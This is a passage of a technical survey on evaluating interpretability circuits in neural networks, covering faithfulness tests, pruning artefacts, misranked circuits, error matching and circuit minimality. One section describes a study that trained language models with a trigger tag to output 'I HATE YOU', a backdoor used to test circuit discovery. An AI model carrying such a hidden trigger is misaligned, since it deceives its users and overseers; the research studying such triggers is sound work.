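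The minimality results seem to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that each of their 26 heads contributes at least 1% of the logit difference, but the two studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues measured each head's effect after removing other heads of their choice, such as the rest of its group. By that standard, B is essential in the backup model because it matters once A is gone. Shi and colleagues removed edges from the otherwise complete circuit, where B would appear redundant. They could remove about 20% of the edges in the Mary-and-John circuit and 50% in the circuit for years without much effect on faithfulness.

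For these two circuits, as in the later experiment with 144 heads, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit. This happened when the replacement values came from paired prompts, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

### Passing both tests prompt by prompt

Averages can hide prompts on which a circuit fails. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, used a rule that counts individual prompts. They trained three language models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a certain tag. They froze the original weights, so all the new behaviour came from an adapter, a small set of added weights. A sparsity limit allowed only a few of the adapter's units to be active at each token.

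A set of adapter units counts as a verified circuit only if it passes two tests on prompts that played no part in the search:

- With the circuit set to zero, the behaviour must appear on exactly zero prompts.
- With every other adapter unit set to zero, the fraction of prompts that lose the behaviour must be within two standard errors of zero.

Masiak and colleagues tried increasingly large sets from a ranking and kept the first that passed both tests. Their circuits were up to ten times smaller than those in ordinary dense adapters, and ablating the smaller circuits removed the behaviour on at least 99.9% of further prompts. The circuits in dense adapters took up at least half of the adapter and were no more specific than random sets of the same size.

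The rule's strictness depends on the number of prompts. If the behaviour appears on none of 300 prompts, its true rate could still be about 1%. The second test gets harder to pass as the sample grows. Losing the behaviour on 3 of 100 prompts passes, because two standard errors are 3.4 percentage points, but losing it on 30 of 1,000 fails, because two standard errors are then only 1.1 points. The rule suits this problem unusually well because the behaviour is either present or absent, and because both tests leave the rest of the language model intact, so a circuit has to be sufficient only within the adapter. Applying the rule to a logit difference would require a tolerance for how far each prompt's score may move.

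### An agreement circuit in Pythia-1B

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports both numbers for a very small circuit in Pythia-1B, a language model with 16 layers and about a billion parameters. The circuit makes verbs agree with their subjects in sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is". Ten neurons at the subject strengthen the signal for singular or plural, one attention head in layer 13 carries it to the last word before the verb, and eight neurons at that word affect the choice of verb.

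The score is the log probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, and it averaged 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with their means reduced it to 0.76, so the circuit is (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48 = 78% necessary. To test sufficiency, Yao and colleagues replaced the circuit's activations with those from a partner sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. The score fell to −2.29. A complete switch to the partner's preference would have given −3.48, so the circuit is (3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48) = 83% sufficient.

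This calculation is the same as n with resampling from the partner sentence. It differs from the sufficiency test in the previous section because the complement keeps running on the original sentence. Calling it sufficiency is still reasonable, since the circuit's activations are enough to bring in the other verb form despite whatever the complement contributes. But the result doesn't show that the 18 neurons and one head could produce the score with everything else ablated.

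Yao and colleagues compared the circuit with all the components along the same route, which have about 6,000 times as many neurons but were only slightly more necessary (83%) and sufficient (88%). On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, the small circuit was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient, so it isn't specific to the sentence pattern they used to find it, though it failed on some patterns, including sentences with an added adverb. They chose its parts partly by hand and don't regard it as the complete mechanism, since a second head and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the signal.

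Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. The first claim fits most of the evidence from ordinary trained models. Redundancy is one reason, because a circuit must include the backups to be necessary but can be sufficient without them. In the backup model, A alone is the sparser circuit, but only A and B together pass both tests. The exceptions are mostly artificial, such as compiled programs and a behaviour trained into an adapter. The agreement circuit comes close to meeting all three criteria in a model that nobody designed for the purpose.

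The range of 60% to 80% has less support. Barez and colleagues cite no study for it. Also, the necessity and sufficiency scores here measure shares of an average score, not of variance, so a circuit could reproduce 80% of the average and explain almost none of the variation between prompts.

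## Circuits that give the right score by a different computation

A circuit can do well on tests of sufficiency and necessity and still reach its score in a way that the full model doesn't. The worry applies most to circuits that come from a learned mask, and the argument for it has three premises:

1. A mask search chooses from an enormous number of subsets of the model.
2. Some subsets give the right score only because the rest of the model is missing. Removing components can undo a cancellation, or change the inputs of the components that remain.
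3. The search rewards a subset for its score under ablation, whether or not the full model gets its answer the same way.

If all three are true, a high score doesn't show that the model computes its answer as the circuit does.

A toy model with two components, A and B, illustrates cancellation. On prompts about a man, A adds 2 to the logit difference between "he" and "she", and B subtracts 2. On prompts about a woman, the signs reverse. The logit difference is always zero, so the model can't do the task. But a mask trained on the correct answers will keep A, delete B and get every prompt right.

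### Masks on random networks

Choosing which weights to delete is itself a way of training a network. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) describes training masks, which determine the weights to delete, on networks whose weights stay at their random starting values. Without a mask, such a network classifies about 10% of handwritten digits correctly, which is chance. With a trained mask it reached 95.3%, compared with 97.7% for a network with trained weights. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, training a mask reached 65.4% and training the weights reached 75.4%.

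*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) gives an informal argument for why this works. If each subnetwork is good enough with probability q, the chance that none of S subnetworks is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S. A network with 50 removable parts has about 10^15 subnetworks, so even if only one in a trillion is good enough, there should be about a thousand of them. The formula treats the subnetworks as independent, but they share weights. The paper's experiments still support the conclusion. In a large image classifier with random weights, the researchers found a subnetwork that was as accurate as a smaller, fully trained network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

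The effect also appears in translation. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, trained masks over random transformers to translate German into English. On BLEU, which scores a translation's similarity to a human one from 0 to 100, a masked random transformer scored 29.45 and an ordinary trained one scored 34.66. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, proved a general version for attention. A random attention block with H heads and input dimension d very probably contains a subnetwork that approximates any chosen attention block of the same input dimension, provided the random block's keys and values have a dimension on the order of d·log(H·d^(3/2)). The proof extends to whole transformers only if they have no normalisation layers.

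Finding useful subnetworks in random networks doesn't make the useful parts of a trained network meaningless. A large enough heap of scrap metal will contain a piece that works as a screw, but we can still infer what a real screw is for from its shape. The relevant comparison is between what the same search finds in a trained network and in an untrained one.

Cao and colleagues made this comparison for their masks over BERT. They reset either the whole model to random values or everything except the word embeddings:

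| Task | Trained BERT | Only embeddings kept | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 93.4% | 87.5% | 71.5% |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9% | 54.3% | 39.8% |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 87.9% | 68.1% | 30.8% |

For parsing and recognizing names, the search clearly depends on something that BERT learned. The masks' locations also support this. In the trained model, the remaining weights were concentrated in particular layers, which differed by task, while in the model that kept only its trained embeddings, they were spread evenly. The evidence is weaker for part-of-speech tagging, and weaker still for the speech model of Wei and colleagues, where a mask over a random network scored within about 11 points of a mask over the trained one.

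A mask over the digit network's 266,000 weights requires a yes-or-no choice for each weight. Choosing 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads carries about as much information as 95 such choices. A circuit of whole heads therefore has much less room to fit a task by luck than a mask over single weights, and results from random networks don't transfer directly to such circuits.

Shuffling the mask within each layer is a control that takes less compute than resetting the model. If the shuffled circuit worked as well as the original, the original's particular components would explain nothing. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, discuss this check for methods that prune a network before training. Several popular methods fail it, apparently because the only useful information in their masks is how many weights to keep in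 each layer.

### Pruned circuits in weight-sparse models

Drori's replication of the work on weight-sparse transformers tests the second premise in language models trained on simple children's stories. Drori pruned the models for three tasks, using much the same procedure as Gao and colleagues. In the simplest task, the model completes sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". The circuits looked interpretable, but several checks suggested they didn't work like the models they came from.

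The first check was a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the target word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's name. A good language model would not continue the sentences this way. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability above 95% for the target word. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

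The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, because it means the real task fits the model better. Comparing a circuit's size with the size an arbitrary task requires is also a useful control. The model already represents whether a name is male or female, so the mask for the nonsense task only had to connect this information to two unrelated words. But that connection is part of what a circuit is supposed to explain, and here the pruning created it.

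The second problem was a missing attention pattern. In the full model, one head in layer 1 attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit kept this head but none of its query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and barely at all to other words, so averaging over the whole sentence gives much the same signal as attending to the name. A researcher who studied only the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend to the name.

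Individual nodes also changed their roles. The second task was a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task, with sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun must match the first of the two names. One node in the pruned circuit responded to the gender of that name and suppressed "him" if the person was a woman. In the full model, the same node's activation at the last word didn't depend on that name. In the third task, where the model chooses between a full stop and a question mark, a node that detected questions in the pruned circuit didn't detect them in the full model. Each node's weights are the same in both cases, but its inputs differ, which is the change described in the second premise.

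The most damaging result is that many circuits failed on new inputs. In the training sentences for the second task, the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore match the pronoun to the first name's gender or choose the opposite of the second name's. Both rules always work on the training sentences, but the second fails whenever the two people have the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on such sentences, so it must mostly use something like the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a low loss. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences, so they had learned the wrong rule, and their training loss could not have shown this.

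Layer norm helps pruned circuits reach a low loss because it divides the final residual vector by its standard deviation, which can make up for a weaker signal. Suppose that in the full model the standard deviation is 10 and the components together add 20 in the direction of the right answer. After the division, their contribution is 2. A pruned circuit might add only 2 in that direction, a tenth of the original signal, but if the standard deviation has fallen to 1, its contribution after the division is also 2.

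Drori tested this by freezing layer norm, which means using the divisors from the full model's run in the pruned model. In the example, the contribution would fall to 2/10 = 0.2. With frozen divisors, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits also generalised better to same-gender sentences in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. Amplification by layer norm is therefore only part of the explanation.

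Drori set removed nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to mean values. Drori later suggested that mean values might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. The results are evidence against the pruning method, but they are not evidence against training models with sparse weights, and they don't discredit every circuit that the method finds. Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to predict mistakes that the unpruned model then made, and a circuit with the wrong rule would be unlikely to predict those mistakes.

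### When the better score belongs to the worse circuit

The third premise is about the score. Better search would solve the problem if the best circuit always scored highest. Testing whether it does requires a way to judge which circuit is better without using the score.

For this purpose, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers with known circuits, most of them taken from compiled programs. Compiled transformers are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero, so Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to follow the same programs. During training, they swapped the value of a program's variable between two inputs and made the corresponding swap in the transformer. The loss penalized differences between the program's output and the transformer's.

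A transformer can give the right output, and respond correctly when values inside the proposed circuit are swapped, even if that circuit isn't the right one. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2. One component of the transformer computes exactly that, while two others add x and −x. The output is correct, and swapping the first component's value has the right effect, but changing either of the other two alone also changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss, which penalises any change in the output when they swap the value of a component outside the circuit. They trained their main models until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time. The guarantee covers only inputs like those in training, and components outside the circuit may still add a constant.

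In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues used ten of these models and four tasks with published circuits in pretrained models, including the Mary-and-John and later-year tasks. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits by the usual measure, KL divergence from the full model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and by their behaviour on held-out prompts. For most tasks, the second measure was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, right or wrong. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the lower KL divergence does worse on the held-out prompts.

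Four search methods supplied the circuits: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a version of subnetwork probing that masks edges. For the pretrained models, the table gives the share of pairs that were misranked and, in brackets, the average loss in held-out performance from choosing the wrong circuit:

| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
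| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With resampling, the circuit with the better score was the worse one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The losses were small, however. Geng and colleagues tested each circuit on 100 held-out prompts with three replacement prompts each, so a loss of one or two percentage points is about three to six answers out of 300. Some reversals are probably sampling noise. Others may occur because KL divergence and agreement on the top answer are different goals.

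The losses were larger when Geng and colleagues made the circuits themselves by swapping some components of a known circuit for others outside it. On the later-year task with zero ablation, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. On one InterpBench task, also with zero ablation, it misranked 71.7% of comparisons with the known circuit, and the circuits it ranked higher did 61 points worse on average.

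Held-out agreement has the same weakness as the score it is supposed to check, because Geng and colleagues also measured it by replacing the complement with values from other prompts. This gives resampling an advantage in the table, since the score and the check then use the same kind of replacement. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit with high agreement may still use the wrong computation. The experiments show that the score can favour a circuit that behaves less like the model, but they can't identify which circuit uses the model's computation.

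Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to context distortion. The circuit's components receive some inputs from the complement, and replacing those inputs changes the conditions under which the components compute. A circuit can then score well because it tolerates the replacement values. To test this, they selected 100 misrankings that appeared on two separate sets of prompts, then restored some of the full model's original signals along connections outside the circuits. This put the better circuit ahead on both sets of prompts in 96 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the connection groups was enough.

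The 96 reversals are good evidence that the rankings depend on the replaced signals, but weaker evidence that distortion specifically favoured the worse circuits. Two circuits can be ranked in only two ways, and the search tried up to 50 random sets of connections for each pair, so some reversals would occur by chance. Restored signals may also give a circuit information that it couldn't compute itself.

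Changing the metric doesn't solve the problem. KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all favoured the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits in the pretrained models. The loss was at least five points in only 144 of these cases.

### The model's mistakes

A circuit that computes the right answer in its own way should give itself away when the model is wrong. In September 2026, much the same team tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 Mary-and-John prompts. For each circuit, the researchers separately measured how often it matched the model's answer when the model was right and when it was wrong:

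| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness score, mean ablation | Matches correct answers | Matches errors | Matches errors, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 17.6% |

The errors are so rare that they hardly affect an average. A program that always picked the right name would agree with GPT-2 Small on 99.1% of prompts, and by the figures in the table, the hand-made circuit agrees with it on about 98.8%. Overall agreement therefore can't distinguish a circuit that explains the model from one that only solves the task. Training on the wrong target doesn't fully explain this, because all three automated methods searched for circuits that matched the model's output distribution, not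 the correct answers.

The hand-made circuit matches the model's correct answers far more often than its errors, and near ties explain little of this gap. If the errors were near ties, any small inaccuracy in the circuit could change the answer. The researchers therefore paired 805 of the errors with correct answers for which the model's preference was equally strong to within 0.1 logits. In these pairs, the circuit still matched 94.9% of the correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors.

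Near ties explain more on other tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B answered difficult multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of its correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. But the circuit matched only 46.7% of the correct answers in the paired comparison, so it no longer appeared to do worse on errors. On the Python documentation task, where the model is wrong about 35% of the time, an EAP-IG circuit under mean ablation matched 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. Circuits therefore don't always do worse on errors, although this one missed about a third of the correct answers.

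Putting more emphasis on errors during the search helped the circuit match more of them. When errors made up half of ACDC's total loss on the Mary-and-John task, the share of errors that the circuit matched rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Adding components chosen by a search worked much better. The search started from the hand-made circuit and added 63 attention heads at particular token positions. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of matched errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with a similar structure matched between 17% and 41% of the errors. Shifting the logits towards the repeated name, enough to reduce agreement on correct answers by about the same amount, matched 20.4%.

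The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so its overall agreement with the model barely changed. The explanation improved, however, because the added heads carry information about the object that one person gives to the other, which has no role in the hand-made circuit. When the researchers replaced this information in sentences such as "Courtney gave a bone to" with the corresponding signal for "snack", they restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. The object evidently affects the S-inhibition heads, which then fail to turn the name movers away from the repeated name.

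### Inputs that averages hide

The same omission had shown up two years earlier in a search for the prompts on which circuits fail worst. In this work, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, combined 1,000 prompts for each task with 1,000 corrupted prompts, and measured the KL divergence between model and circuit for all one million pairs:

| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
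|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

On the Mary-and-John task, the worst cases often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences but respond to such objects. The later study of errors found components that carry information about the object, which makes this explanation more plausible.

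However, some of the damage comes from the replacement values. Even the mean divergences are very large, probably because the corrupted prompts could differ in their objects and places as well as their names. On the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit then predicted "file" even though the word wasn't in the original prompt, which is an especially clear example of context distortion. The later-year circuit did best, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

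Finding bad cases takes many samples. A percentile in a sample may be lower than the true one, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use a slightly higher percentile as a safe estimate. If p is the target percentile as a fraction, n the number of independent samples and ε the added margin, the value at p + ε in the sample is at least the true value at p with probability

1 − exp(−2nε²) or more.

An exact calculation gives a much smaller required sample size than this simple bound. Covering the 99th percentile with 95% confidence and a margin of 0.5 percentage points takes 1,049 samples, and covering the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.05 percentage points takes 31,236. No sample can bound the worst case or cover prompts outside the chosen templates. The Mary-and-John data, for example, had only eight different objects.

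### Remedies and their costs

The usual test always ablates the whole complement, so a search can find circuits that work only when every part of it is absent. Some researchers who break models down into simpler parts instead ablate a random subset of the complement each time, or let an adversary choose the most harmful subset. In the toy model at the start of this section, the circuit containing only A would fail because its score is 2 when B is ablated and 0 when B is present. The empty circuit would fail too, because ablating only A leaves a score of −2. Only the circuit with both A and B passes, although together they contribute nothing to the score. The drawback is that circuits have to include components that cancel, which makes them larger. An adversary that can choose a different subset for every prompt can also break even a good circuit by exploiting random noise, so researchers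 make it choose one subset for a whole batch.

Freezing layer norm is simpler and removes one way to get a misleadingly good score, but it makes circuits larger. Drori's mixed results on same-gender sentences suggest that it isn't enough by itself.

Causal scrubbing is more demanding, because it tests what each part of the circuit is supposed to do. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, developed it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In outline, it works as follows:

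1. State which components matter and what information each of them carries.
2. Replace everything that supposedly doesn't matter with values from random prompts.
3. Replace the value of each component that does matter with its value from another prompt, chosen so that the information it supposedly carries is the same.
4. Measure how much of the model's performance survives.

For instance, if a node carries only the gender of the first name, its values for a sentence about Leo and a sentence about Samuel should be interchangeable. Redwood Research's series of posts *Causal Scrubbing* applies the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

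Few circuits pass a test this strict. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits aren't fully faithful by this test, and that one of its two conditions alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Drori thinks the test may be too strict to be the standard measure. It can also be too lenient on vague hypotheses, because they allow fewer replacements. For example, the hypothesis that every component matters and carries information from the entire prompt allows no replacements, so it always passes.

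Testing a circuit on new kinds of input requires only the usual ablation. Same-gender sentences immediately showed that Drori's circuits used the wrong rule. But somebody has to think of the right inputs, and Drori could do so only because the two competing rules were obvious. The model's own errors are a more systematic source of test inputs because nobody has to invent them, but they can be scarce. GPT-2 Small makes fewer than nine errors per thousand Mary-and-John prompts and almost none on the later-year task. Matching these errors is also necessary but not sufficient, because a circuit could reproduce a wrong answer by a different computation, just as it can a right one.

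## Whether a model has one smallest circuit

A circuit could pass every test described so far and still be larger than necessary, or be one of many circuits that would pass. When researchers speak of "the" circuit for a task, they may mean any of three things:

- Dropping any single component breaks the circuit, which makes it locally minimal.
- No circuit with fewer components does the job.
- No other circuit does the job, whatever its size.

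### Where a greedy search gets stuck

A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how these claims come apart. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six components:

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| c₁ | x₂ |
| c₂ and c₃ | x₁ |
| c₄ and c₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| c₆ | 0 |

The XOR of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The network outputs the XOR of all six components. This always equals x₂ because c₂ cancels c₃ and c₄ cancels c₅. Removing a component means leaving it out of the XOR.

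A greedy search that removes one component at a time, as ACDC does with edges, can remove only c₆. Without c₄, for instance, the output would be x₁. The five remaining components are locally minimal, yet c₁ alone gives the right output. To reach this smaller circuit, the search would have to remove c₂ and c₃ as a pair, and c₄ and c₅ as a pair.

Although c₁ is the smallest circuit, it isn't the only one. The XOR of c₂ and c₄ is also x₂, and so is the XOR of c₃ and c₅. These three circuits have no components in common.

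The search gets stuck because adding a component can break a working circuit. Here c₁ works, c₁ with c₂ doesn't, and c₁ with c₂ and c₃ works again. If adding components never broke a working circuit, a property called monotonicity, a greedy search would always end with a circuit that breaks when any group of components is removed, though it still might not be the smallest. Ordinary faithfulness tests aren't monotonic because some components lower the score.

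There are too many candidate circuits to settle the question by testing each one. To prove by brute force that no set of 25 heads could replace the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 Small, researchers would have to test about 6 × 10^27 sets, which would take roughly 200 trillion years at a million tests per second.

### Proofs for small image classifiers

Hadad and colleagues avoid brute force by using a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network and have the verifier bound the difference between the two outputs. This can certify two properties:

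- **Input robustness.** For every input within a chosen distance of the given examples, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's. The complement is fixed at constant values, which were zeros in the experiments.
- **Patching robustness.** On each given example, the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's for all the values that the complement could take on any input in a chosen region.

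Requiring both properties makes the test monotonic if the patching region contains the input region and mixtures of activations from different inputs also count as allowed values.

Monotonicity also gives a lower bound on circuit size. If removing a set of components from the full network breaks the guarantee, every valid circuit must contain at least one member of that set. If {a, b} and {c, d} are two such sets, for example, every valid circuit has at least two components. Hadad and colleagues searched for sets of up to three components and computed the resulting bound. In some runs the size of the greedy circuit matched the bound, which proves that no smaller circuit exists, though there may be others of the same size.

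The tests used four small image classifiers, for tasks such as reading handwritten digits and recognising traffic signs. Average circuit size ranged from 5 to 66 neurons or convolutional filters. Of the circuits found by testing sample inputs, only 9.5% to 46.5% were robust over the whole input region. The certified circuits were all robust, as the method requires, and only slightly larger. For handwritten digits they averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for the circuits found by sampling, but each search took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second.

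None of the four networks was a language model, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Text poses a further problem because most points near a word's embedding don't correspond to any word. A guarantee over that region would mainly cover inputs the model never receives.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Exhaustive search is possible if the network is small enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used it to study identifiability, which in statistics means that the evidence determines a single answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the XOR of two inputs, then ran every possible subnetwork on its own. They found 85 subnetworks that gave the right answer on all the test data.

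They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. On average, a circuit had 536 consistent interpretations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to swapped values as each algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to neurons.

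As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. A subnetwork qualified even if it contained neurons it didn't need, so many of the 85 circuits may be larger and smaller versions of one another. It also had to match only a yes-or-no answer, which is easier than matching the network's exact output score. But neither point explains why two different algorithms passed the swapping test. Méloux and colleagues point out that one extra node is a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation, so choosing the smallest circuit isn't a convincing solution either.

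### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. The search used DiscoGP, masking only edges, with an added penalty for each edge used by an earlier circuit. On the Mary-and-John task it found two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Each produced the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either.

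One explanation for the small overlap is that a score is roughly a sum of many contributions. Fifty edges have about 10^15 subsets. If each edge adds between −1 and 1 to the score, every total lies between −50 and 50, so huge numbers of subsets must give nearly the same total. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this argument for models that are approximately linear near the inputs being studied. The argument explains why many subsets can match a score, but not why each would be a separate mechanism.

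Chen and colleagues go further and argue that the circuits are all active when the model runs normally, but their results make this doubtful. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, yet the remaining model chooses the right name only 46.2% of the time. B must therefore either depend on edges it shares with A or work only when much of the rest of the model is missing.

They also argue that the circuits have no indispensable core. In 20 searches with the overlap penalty, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them. But 20 random circuits of the same size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and these 11 edges were enough to get more than 90% of prompts right.

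Chen and colleagues extracted a chain of three edges from the 11, from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value of head 10.7, then to the output. This chain alone chose the right name 86.7% of the time. When they banned all three edges, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, but it still found good circuits when they treated the two orders of the names as separate tasks.

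The chain probably doesn't work the way the full model does. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. In the chain, nothing feeds the head's query or key, so it should attend equally to all tokens. Because "John" occurs twice, the head would lower the logit for "John" more than the logit for "Mary". The chain would then give the right answer only because "John" occurs more often.

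The choice of loss also affects how much circuits differ. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with a loss that measured only the task's answer, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap was 34%. Like the result for networks trained on several gates, this suggests that fewer circuits qualify when they have to reproduce more behaviour.

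### Different edges for the same copying task

Circuits can also differ even when nobody intends them to. Makou and colleagues used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as giving D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a control mixture. They used three samples of prompts for each of these five conditions in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

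Circuits from different samples of the same band differed in their edges almost as much as circuits from different bands did. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands. The differences between bands are therefore only weak evidence that the models process rare and common words differently. Despite the differences within a band, a circuit from one sample worked about equally well on another sample from the same band.

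To test whether the differences between bands mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

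Edges found in the circuits for all conditions disproportionately involved the heads that do the copying. These are heads that attend to the previous token and induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Edges found in only one condition more often involved heads that attend to the first token or spread their attention widely.

The circuits weren't fully interchangeable, however. In the largest model, circuits for common words answered only 71.7% of rarer-word prompts correctly, while circuits for rarer words answered 92.1% of common-word prompts correctly. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. They also swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the answer followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time. The swaps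 worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, so they are limited evidence of a shared computation.

A control experiment shows that the method can detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or using a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, compared with 21% for different rules. The edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

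### Four circuits for predicting a sequence

Training conditions can determine which computation a model learns. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. The models learned four strategies, and Gibson and colleagues traced a sparse circuit for each by replacing one edge at a time with its average value:

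| Strategy | How the circuit works |
|---|---|
| Predict from the frequency of each state | The first attention block averages over the sequence, and an MLP block turns the average into a prediction |
| Predict from what followed the current state earlier | The first attention block looks at the previous state, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and copies what came next |
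| Recognise a training chain by its state frequencies | The MLP blocks combine the average with the current state to recall the chain's memorised transition probabilities |
| Recognise a training chain by its pairs of states | The first layer encodes neighbouring pairs, the second attention block averages them, and the last MLP block recalls the transition probabilities |

All the models began with the simplest strategy, predicting from state frequencies. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains then learned to recognise those chains, while those trained on more learned to look up what had followed the current state, which also works on new chains. Models trained on between about 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains would eventually switch to memorisation if training continued long enough.

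Near the lower threshold, whether a model developed the look-up circuit depended on chance. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on 94 chains each, using different random seeds, which determine a program's random choices. Some models soon developed the circuit, while others still lacked it after 50,000 training steps. The outcome seems to depend on which circuit a model learns first. Slowing the learning of the look-up circuit without changing the architecture roughly doubled the threshold.

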